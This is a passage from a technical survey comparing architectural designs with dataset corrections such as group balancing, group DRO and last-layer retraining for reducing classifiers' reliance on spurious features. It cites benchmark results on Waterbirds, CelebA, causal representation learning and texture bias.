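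Buchholz and colleagues' method scored 0.285 when given 60,000 images from the device. It scored 0.891 on simulated images that lacked the device's natural noise. The original theorem can be extended to additive noise, but the strength of this device's noise depends on the filters. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process.

Two other methods failed on both the real and the simulated images. The first, which compares different measurements of the same scene, recovered the colours of the light but not the filter angles, even though one of its inputs was a sensor that measured an angle almost perfectly. The second, CITRIS, which uses sequences with known interventions, found almost none of the variables. A network trained with the true values as labels could recover all five variables, so the images did contain the information. Failing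 on such a simple device is strong evidence that these methods are not ready for ordinary photographs.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *CausalVerse*, using about 200,000 images, as well as videos, from detailed simulations of people, physical experiments, robots and traffic. They applied several methods without adjusting the data to suit them. The next table averages the results over three physical experiments. The second column uses the same correlation score as before, and the third shows how much of the variance in the true variables can be predicted from all the learned variables together.

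| Method | Correlation with true variables | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The rotated variables in the X-ray example would score 0.71 in the second column and 1 in the third. Most of these methods show a similar gap, so they captured the information but did not separate it. Controlling which features a classifier uses depends on that separation.

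The data violated the methods' assumptions, which partly explains their results. Sufficient Change, for instance, had only four camera views to use as environments. Its score improved when Chen and colleagues generated enough views and got much worse when the environment labels were wrong. On video, five methods scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

The task a network is trained on also affects the results, even when the causal assumptions stay the same. Li and colleagues kept each method's assumptions fixed and changed only the task. On pictures of a ball on a slope, the score was 0.48 when the network reconstructed the image and 0.62 when it learned to match two altered versions of the same image. On videos of a robot with 57 hidden variables, the score was 0.25 with reconstruction and 0.36 when the network learned to match past frames with the correct future one. When the network filled in missing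 parts of the image, it scored only 0.38 on the ball pictures and 0.08 on the robot videos. Li and colleagues have no theory that predicts which task suits which assumption.

### Learning which kind of stability to require

If these methods worked, they would turn an image into a table of variables, and researchers could then apply invariant causal prediction to that table. Some recent work aims only to find features that stay reliable, which is a simpler goal than recovering every hidden variable.

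Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, take this approach with a method called SaCRL. Their earlier method for anti-causal tasks required engineers to know that the label produces the features. SaCRL instead tries to learn which of three conditions suits the data. For features $\phi(X)$, label $Y$ and environment $E$, the conditions are

$$\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y, \qquad Y \perp E \mid \phi(X), \qquad \phi(X) \perp E.$$

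The first is their earlier condition and the second is the one behind invariant risk minimization (IRM). The third requires the features to have the same distribution everywhere, whatever the labels. For each condition $k$, the program estimates a violation $V_k$, which is zero if the condition holds. It then gives the condition a weight of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta V_j}}.$$

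Suppose the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. With $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, so all three conditions influence training. With $\beta = 50$, the first condition has a weight of 0.98. Training starts with a small $\beta$ and increases it, which avoids settling on one condition while the features are still poor.

The method chose the correct condition in at least 95% of runs on artificial data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on five benchmarks built from published causal networks.

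The results on coloured digits are less convincing. SaCRL reached 45.2% on test images where the colour was misleading, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. But the task has two classes, so all three scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Arjovsky and colleagues' original version of IRM reached 66.9% on their version of the task. Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong condition. That can't be the full explanation, because the environments differ only in colour, so a network that used only shape would meet all three conditions.

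They also tested SaCRL on three collections of real images from DomainBed, each time holding out one source or style of image for testing. Every method trained a small network on features from the same frozen, pretrained ResNet-18.

| Collection | Ordinary training | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

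These gains are on real images, but the researchers chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty using accuracy on the test environment, which engineers could not do in practice. When they trained the whole ResNet-18 on PACS and tested it on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Statistical tests also indicated that none of the three conditions held exactly on any version of PACS.

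Even a larger gain in accuracy would not show that a method had found causes. Chen and colleagues point out that real image collections have no record of the true causal variables, so the gain could also come from other correlations that happen to survive the change. So far, the methods with the strongest guarantees have their best results on simulated data, and there is only modest evidence that causal representation learning improves prediction under changed conditions.

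### Modules that compete for inputs

A related line of work builds the separation into the architecture. It assumes that the world consists of mostly independent mechanisms, such as the motion of one ball and that of another. If each mechanism had its own module in the network, a change to one mechanism should affect only that module. The others would remain useful, and the network could combine them in new ways.

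Recurrent independent mechanisms, a 2019 design by Goyal and colleagues, apply this idea to sequences such as video. The network contains several modules, each with its own memory and rule for updating it. At every step, each module divides its attention weight between the real input and a blank one. The modules that give the most weight to the real input become active and update their memories, while the others mostly keep theirs unchanged. If four modules give the real input weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and the design allows two active modules, the first two become active. Active modules can also read from the others through a second attention step.

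The competition is meant to make modules specialise. A module that is slightly better at one kind of input wins those inputs more often, so it gets more training on them and improves further. As in gradient routing, different inputs train different weights, but here the network determines the assignment itself.

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies competition to the objects in an image. The network has a small number of slots, each a list of numbers intended to describe one object. If $s_{ij}$ is the matching score between slot $i$ and image patch $j$, the slot's share of the patch is

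$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}}},$$

where the sum runs over the slots. In the attention of an ordinary vision transformer, by contrast, the patches compete for influence. Suppose a patch showing a gull's wing has scores of 2 and 0 with two slots. The first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second gets 12%. Each slot then updates itself from a weighted average of its patches, which changes the scores, and the process repeats a few times. In most versions, the network learns by reconstructing the image from the slots, so it needs no labels for the objects.

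On Waterbirds, the bird would ideally get one slot and the background another. A classifier that read only the bird's slot would then have much less access to the background, although the bird's features could still carry traces of it, as with late masking. Someone would also have to choose which slot the classifier reads. Slots would not help with a coloured digit, because its shape and colour would normally end up in the same slot.

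### Whether modules specialise under ordinary training

Modular networks often perform well, but that doesn't show that their modules have specialised. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with artificial data in which they knew the correct division of labour. Each example comes with a rule number $c$. In the simplest task, the input is a pair of numbers and the answer is

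$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

with different values of $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ for each rule. Other tasks used sequences, so that they could test attention and recurrent networks too. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had exactly one module per rule. They compared four designs:

- A monolithic network has no modules and receives the inputs and the rule number.
- A standard modular network learns how much each module should contribute, based on the inputs and the rule number.
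- A third design bases the modules' contributions on the rule number alone, so the other inputs cannot distract it.
- An ideal network has the correct module assigned to each rule in advance.

They trained about 20,000 models, varying the size of the network, the rules and the random seed. To measure the division of labour, they used several scores for two separate problems. Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing. Poor specialisation means that knowing the rule says little about which module is active. The following invented cases, with two rules and two modules, show one score of each kind, where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

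| Division of labour | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles its own rule | 0 | 0 |
| Each module does 90% of the work on its own rule and 10% on the other | 0 | 0.47 |
| Both modules do half the work on each rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles both rules | 1 | 1 |

The ideal network was usually the most accurate, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Specialisation is therefore useful, but ordinary training did not produce it. The standard modular networks did only slightly better than the monolithic ones, and with few rules the monolithic networks were often as good or better. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules increased. Basing the modules' contributions on the rule number alone improved specialisation only slightly.

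A likely reason is that the loss depends only on the final answer. Every module in these networks receives the rule number, so a single module can learn several rules. If two modules learn the same two rules and each contributes half of every answer, the loss is as low as if each had specialised in one rule. Both arrangements fit the training data equally well, just as $z$ and $u$ fit unlabelled X-rays equally well.

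The networks had advantages that engineers rarely have, including unlimited data, the right number of modules and an explicit rule number. Real images don't come with a number that identifies the mechanism. On the other hand, Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings for all the models because tuning so many was impractical, and better settings might have produced more specialisation.

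They suggest adding losses, such as one that spreads the work evenly across modules. That would address collapse, but modules can share the work evenly without specialising, as the third case in the table shows. A stronger remedy is to control what each module learns from. Jin and colleagues did this with removable experts in language models by deciding which text could update them, which required knowing which text was hazardous.

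The experiment also does not show how much specialisation would help against shortcuts. Its tests under changed conditions used more widely spread inputs or sequences of a different length, but none included a spurious feature whose link to the answer changed. A module that specialised perfectly in one rule could still rely on a shortcut within that rule.

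## How architectural designs compare with dataset corrections in practice

Dataset corrections are much simpler than selective architectures. An engineer who knows that the background is misleading can balance the training images by background, confirm the balance by counting, and train any network on the result. A new architecture can't be checked this way, and it changes how the network learns every feature. It may also be incompatible with an existing model's weights, and engineers still have to tune it on images where the background doesn't predict the label. These are the usual reasons why dataset corrections are easier to develop, but the evidence supports some of them better than others.

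### Balancing the groups

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary training and group DRO with two kinds of balancing. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 images in CelebA. The paper's version of reweighting draws training examples equally often from each group.

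They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text. One of the text datasets was MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Its spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
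|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, even though it discards more than 95% of the images in Waterbirds and CelebA. It was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. The exception was MultiNLI, where negation words appear in only about 7% of the training examples. A network can't perform well using those words alone, so it has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards a lot of data to correct a mild problem.

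Reweighting and subsampling also behave differently over long training runs. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that group DRO fails without strong regularisation. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has no worst group left to improve. A stronger penalty on large weights, or early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points in their experiments.

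The same balancing procedure worked on photographs and text without redesign, which supports the claim that corrections carry over between models. The training settings carry over less easily. For each method and dataset, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, ran each one five times, and chose the best using validation examples with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Simple corrections therefore also depend on data in which the spurious link is broken.

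The baseline depends on tuning too. The 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for the same type of network. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% across experiments. So unless developers tuned both networks equally carefully, a new architecture that beats an ordinary one by a few points may be no better.

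### Retraining only the last layer

An even cheaper correction leaves nearly the whole network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, treat a classifier as two functions, $m = h \circ e$. The first, $e$, contains all the layers that turn an image into a list of features. The second, $h$, is the last layer, which calculates a weighted sum of those features for each class. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

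1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Freeze $e$ and discard $h$.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

The third step is logistic regression, so it takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the regression on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights to use more of the held-out data. A penalty discourages the use of unnecessary features in the new layer.

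| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR matched group DRO without using group labels for the training images. Both methods lowered average accuracy, because the average weights each group by its share of the biased training set, where the shortcut usually works.

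This result suggests that the ordinary network had useful information about the birds but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on data with no bias-conflicting images scored 38.4% in the worst group on normal test images, but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

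Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from biased data, however, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a new last layer on balanced images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the rest of the network had also trained on Waterbirds, so most of the features it needed came from its ImageNet training.

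Better evidence comes from images in which Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple picture above a more complex one. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 and was the spurious feature. The bottom half showed harder digits, clothing, or cars and trucks, and was the core feature. When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the harder digits and the clothing accurately, but not the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer classified all three almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut. Networks therefore often learn a core feature that they barely use, but a much simpler feature that perfectly predicts the label can still prevent them from learning it well.

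Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced images, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. After this step, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset they tried. Group DRO had evidently improved the weights in the last layer and left the underlying features much the same.

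The balanced images are what make the method work. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. They found no improvement when the two sets had the same balance of groups. Methods that seem to succeed without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives held-out example $i$ a weight of

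$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class and $\gamma$ controls the strength. If $\gamma$ is 4, an image with $\hat{p}_i = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat{p}_i = 0.95$. Since the network mostly fails on bias-conflicting images, this raises the weight of the rare groups.

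Retraining the last layer also can't supply features that the network lacks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical images and found that the network could still rely on spurious features. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* used group DRO to fit only the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training run. Worst-group accuracy was 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, compared with published figures of 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO networks that trained every layer. The test sets also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a good last layer is not always enough.

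### Architecture compared with data and pretraining

If ordinary networks already contain many core features, the choice of architecture may matter less than it seems. Research on texture bias tests this directly. Image classifiers often recognise objects by texture when people would use shape. To measure this, researchers show a network pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. The network's shape bias is the percentage of its decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

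Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first checked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn. They trained networks on such conflicting pictures, with either the shape or the texture as the label. The networks learned shape at least as easily, so the design of the network does not force it to use texture. They then varied other parts of the usual training on ImageNet:

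| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace convolution with attention | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Replace label prediction with a task that matches altered copies of an image | 21.9% | 37.0% |
| Keep label prediction but use the same image alterations as that task | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Distort colours, blur images and add noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| Also use larger crops, apply the alterations more often and train longer | 19.5% | 62.2% |

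In the second and third rows, the new training task appears to reduce texture bias, but the altered images alone reduce it slightly more. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the task with the reduction. The same mistake is possible when a new architecture comes with its own training recipe.

Architecture had some effect on whether networks relied on shape or texture. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, but all of them still favoured texture. Only changes to the training images produced networks that mostly used shape, and those changes lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1%.

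Last-layer retraining was less effective against texture bias than it was on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images without their normal textures, shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) applied formal significance tests to published algorithms for reducing texture bias and found that some had no significant effect.

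Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA and found no consistent difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers in robustness to spurious features. An earlier study had reported that transformers were more robust, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds for one pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network also pretrained on the large version. On both datasets, the models with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The largest ConvNeXt models reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, well above the results of specialised methods on ResNet-50.

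Pretraining accounts for much of this. The larger version of ImageNet includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds, and one ConvNeXt model scored 94% on Waterbirds before training on any of its images and only 94.3% afterward. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. This applies to architectures too, because a high score may come from a network's pretrained weights.

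*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) argues for a larger role for architecture, particularly networks that send each input to a few of many small expert networks. Mittal and colleagues' results suggest caution in attributing any advantage of these networks to specialised experts, because the modules in their experiments did not specialise under ordinary training. The advantage could also come from greater capacity or pretraining, and only comparisons that vary one of these three factors while holding the other two fixed can separate them.

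All these studies compare standard architectures, none of them designed to ignore a particular kind of feature. They show that switching from one standard architecture to another is a poor way to remove a shortcut. They provide less evidence about designs such as hard masking, which blocks information that a standard network would use.

### Why new architectures are harder to develop

The clearest obstacle for architectural designs is that some cannot use pretrained weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or on a satellite-image task, although the gap was much smaller on CelebA. Losing pretrained weights may therefore outweigh the benefit of such a design. But iFAM avoids this problem by starting from a pretrained transformer, and Le and colleagues avoid it by taking their subnetworks from a network that has finished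 training.

The second obstacle is that changing a component can affect every feature the network learns. The activation function that Teney and colleagues learned on CIFAR-10 made networks worse on MNIST. Corrections can also have side effects, such as the loss of ImageNet accuracy in the texture experiments. Random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining, probably because a blank patch can hide a whole bird but rarely the whole background. The cause of such a failure is easier to find in the altered images than in a network's weights.

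Both approaches need special validation images, but this weakens the case for new architectures more. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that someone who has group-labelled images can use them to train part of the model instead of only choosing its settings. OccamNets were tuned on images without the spurious correlations. A fair test of such a design would compare it with last-layer retraining on the same images. A design that needs no such images would have an advantage, but the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that this is true only where the design's assumption about the features holds.

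Experiments on architectures are also slow. With the tuning procedure of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, each new version of a network would need 250 training runs per dataset. DFR has one main setting, the strength of the penalty, and engineers can adjust it without retraining the rest of the network.

### Combining corrected data with a changed network

Dataset corrections and architectural changes can also support each other. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, typically of the form "if A and B are true, then C is true". The network could answer directly or write out the steps of the proof first.

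Randomly generated problems contain shortcuts. For example, statements that appear more often in the problem are more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.431. Vompa and Tammet made three changes:

- **Corrected data.** They added altered copies of problems in which a small change to the facts or rules reversed the answer but left superficial counts almost the same. This reduced the correlation to 0.078.
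- **A different attention mask.** In a standard language model, each word can draw only on earlier words. They let every part of the problem draw on every other part, since a rule may depend on a fact that appears later.
- **A different training objective.** The network learned to give the direct answer and the written proof for the same problem, but neither output could see the other. This was meant to make the direct answer use the same reasoning as the proof.

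They trained networks with every combination of these changes and one other, extra capacity within each layer, which did not help. The next table shows each change's average effect on direct answers, in percentage points. The test problems were structured differently from the training problems, and the longer proofs were longer than any in training.

| Change | Proofs of up to 6 steps | Proofs of 7 to 12 steps |
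|---|---|---|
| New objective | +18.9 | +5.3 |
| New attention mask | +8.4 | +2.8 |
| Corrected data, with the new objective | +7.1 | +9.2 |
| Corrected data, without the new objective | −0.6 | +2.2 |

On the shorter proofs, correcting the data helped only when the objective had also changed. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that relies entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once they are removed. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a pretrained network already represents the core feature. The network also needed enough layers to carry out the reasoning. Networks with 128 layers did about as well answering directly as with written proofs, as long as the proofs were no longer than those in training.

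The experiment separates the effects of data, architecture and objective unusually well, but it uses small networks and artificial logic problems. The new mask is hard to use in multi-turn conversations, and the corrected data still contain more complicated patterns that a network could exploit.

### Where dataset corrections fail

Balancing a dataset requires someone to identify the spurious feature, but people can't always see it. Le and colleagues give the example of frequency patterns in images, which networks can use but people can't see. Counting examples has the same weakness, because it only shows whether the features someone already knows about are balanced.

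A balanced group can also contain hidden variation. If most landbirds on water in the training set are sparrows, for example, a network trained on balanced data might do well on those sparrows but badly on woodpeckers over water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it tested lost worst-group accuracy, although the groups were still defined by the same birds and backgrounds. The paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, was more stable.

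Missing group labels are another problem. Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, infer the rare groups from a first network's mistakes. In tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice had an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, barely above the 73.5% of ordinary training. Without group labels for validation, that accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

Even complete group labels don't help if the training set has no bias-conflicting images. Roder and Schweighofer found that group DRO's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 82.2% with the full training set but 27.6% without those images, which is lower than the 33.4% from ordinary training. Last-layer retraining can still work if the held-out set contains some bias-conflicting images.

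### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Most benchmarks contain one spurious feature, although real images contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced two tests for this problem. UrbanCars contains misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, and ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs to test whether networks use it. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another, even when they were designed to counter shortcuts.

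Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen with a simple linear model. Each feature has a salience, which measures how strongly it influences the prediction. For one kind of training, salience is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right, so a feature that is right 95% of the time has a salience of about 3. A correction "covers" a shortcut if it makes that feature random in the training data. The network then stops using it, and its margin on a group of images is

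$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j,$$

where the sums include only the shortcuts that nobody has covered. The prediction is right if $M$ is positive.

Suppose the car itself has a salience of 2.5, the background 3 and the nearby object 2. These invented numbers give the following margins:

| Test images | No correction | Object covered | Background covered |
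|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts helpful | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Background misleading | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Object misleading | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Both misleading | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a correction, the network correctly classifies a car on a misleading background because the object beside the car supports the right answer. Covering the object removes that support, so the network now gets this group wrong. The error occurs because there is less evidence to outweigh the background, not because the network has learned to use the background more.

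The last column shows that covering only the background makes every margin positive. In this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it may lower accuracy in some groups. Engineers don't have to cover every shortcut, as long as the core feature outweighs the ones that remain. In simulations of the linear model, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. Deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern. But editing only half of the simulated training examples produced just 35% of the predicted losses.

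A program can also damage the car while replacing the background, leaving the image with a label that no longer fits. In the example with the background covered, every group remains correct only if fewer than about 5% of the accepted edits are faulty. With both shortcuts covered, the limit rises to 50%. If the training data are otherwise free of noise, a single bad edit can cause a network that fits the data perfectly to ignore the core feature altogether. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights gives some protection.

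Alavi's own method looks for shortcuts by comparing images that a model gets wrong with those it classifies confidently. When the method could choose from the exact edits the benchmarks' designers had used, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When a program had to generate the edits, the method still improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but the gains were smaller. Finding an unknown shortcut and producing a clean edit for it therefore both remain difficult.

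An architectural design can address several shortcuts with one assumption. Hiding everything outside the bird, for example, removes the sky, the trees and a watermark in the corner without anyone listing them. But the same additive rule suggests that if a design removes only some shortcuts, the network may rely more on the rest.

### Large pretrained models

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that image models, even large foundation models, struggled with multiple shortcuts regardless of their architecture, training data or form of supervision. The high scores that Izmailov and colleagues achieved are consistent with this, because they retrained the last layer on balanced images. Pretraining had given their networks good features, and the retraining determined which ones the networks used.

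Pretrained models rely on some shortcuts more than others. *MiMu* (2025) trained transformers on ImageNet photographs with backgrounds and added watermarks, and found that the models relied only weakly on the watermarks. When several shortcuts were present, performance was often between the levels for each shortcut alone, so adding a shortcut does not always make a model worse.

Less is known about language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Engineers may be unable to change the training data or the network, so they have to choose the examples carefully or correct the answers. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the interaction of several shortcuts as an open problem, which is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. Vompa and Tammet observed that recent open models reason well on logic problems when they write out the steps but do worse when they answer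 directly. Written reasoning may therefore avoid some shortcuts, though their controlled experiments did not test models of that size.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What someone must know in advance | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | The spurious feature and its value in every training example | Discarded data, or careful regularisation | No bias-conflicting examples, or a mild shortcut |
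| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Strong regularisation and extensive tuning | No bias-conflicting examples, or changes within a group |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a small held-out set | A few minutes of computation | The network never learned the core feature |
| Editing images | Which feature to change and how to leave the label valid | An editing program and checks on its output | Unknown shortcuts and faulty edits |
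| Stronger pretraining | Which earlier data contain useful features | A larger model and much more data | The model has good features but still prefers the shortcut |
| Limiting depth and image locations | That the core feature is fairly simple and compact | A modified network with several exits | The two features share the same pixels |
| Hiding the background | That the object is separate from the spurious feature | About 30% more computation in one design | The first stage selects the wrong region |
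| Learned activation function | Validation data that reveal the intended feature | Many rounds of training | Long training can bring the shortcut back |
| Companion network | That the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature | A second network during training | The core feature is the easy one |
| Controlling weight updates | Labels for some examples of what to isolate | Some loss of general ability | Both features appear in every example |
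| Stability across environments | The source of each example, and how the labels arose | Data from many varied environments | Too few environments, or a network that memorises its data |
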